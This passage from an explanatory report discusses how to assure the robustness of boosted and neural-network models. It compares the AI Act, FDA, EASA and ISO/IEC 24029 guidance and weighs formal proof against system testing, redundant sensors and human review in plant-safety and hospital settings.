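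The voluntary international ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, does not cover boosted models, as its title indicates. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of assessment methods, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods. A manufacturer of a boosted model could borrow the general approach of defining a property, a range of inputs and a method of proof. The manufacturer would still need verification tools designed for trees, and could not claim that the series was written for its product.

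| Document | Legal force | Numerical robustness threshold | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with duties from 2027 and 2028 | None | Not required, usable as evidence |
| FDA draft guidance | Non-binding | None | Not required |
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Guidance | None for robustness | Accepted for robustness, expected for some checks on converted models |
| ISO/IEC 24029, Parts 1 and 2 | Voluntary | Apparently none | Part 2 explains how to use it |

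### Proof, testing, redundancy and human review

The best argument for formal proof is that failed attacks are unreliable evidence of robustness, as the phishing model described earlier showed. A proof holds regardless of which attacks the tester tried.

The guarantee is useful only if the budget reflects the disturbances expected in use, and it covers only the model. It does not show that the sensor is connected to the right pump, that the reading arrives on time or that the alarm sounds. Tests of the complete system can reveal such faults. They can also include disturbances that are hard to express as a budget, such as a sticker on a sign or a patient whose readings are hours old. A manufacturer therefore cannot replace system tests with proofs that the model is robust on a high share of inputs.

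Redundancy can protect against model errors and sensor faults if the backup fails independently. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together once in a million uses. If a shared power supply also disables both once in 10,000 uses, they fail together about 100 times as often.

A second model trained on the same data is a weak backup against attackers. In the credit-scoring experiment described earlier, inputs designed to fool a neural network were as damaging to XGBoost as a direct attack. A physical calculation, a mechanical limit or a separately wired sensor is less likely to fail in the same way as the main model.

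Human reviewers need enough time and information that is independent of the model. A nurse can examine a patient whose score looks wrong, but an operator who sees only the model's output has nothing to compare it with. Reviewing alarms also doesn't catch cases where the model should have raised an alarm but didn't. EASA (2026) warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

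According to the same EASA paper, software tools may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs, but tools that people rely on without such a check need qualification in proportion to the risk. By that rule, the case for requiring proof of a boosted model's robustness is strongest where a prediction directly triggers an action, the harm could be severe and no independent check can intervene in time. An automatic shutdown system in a chemical plant could meet all three conditions. If the model cannot pass with a realistic budget, the plant should use a simpler rule or a physical safeguard instead.

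A hospital warning score needs different evidence, because staff can examine the patient and attackers have little access to the inputs. Testing with realistic measurement errors would probably reveal more about patient safety than a proof for an arbitrary perturbation size. If the model is small enough, proofs can still add something with little effort, for example by identifying patients whose alert would change if the breath count were off by one. Staff could then repeat that measurement first.
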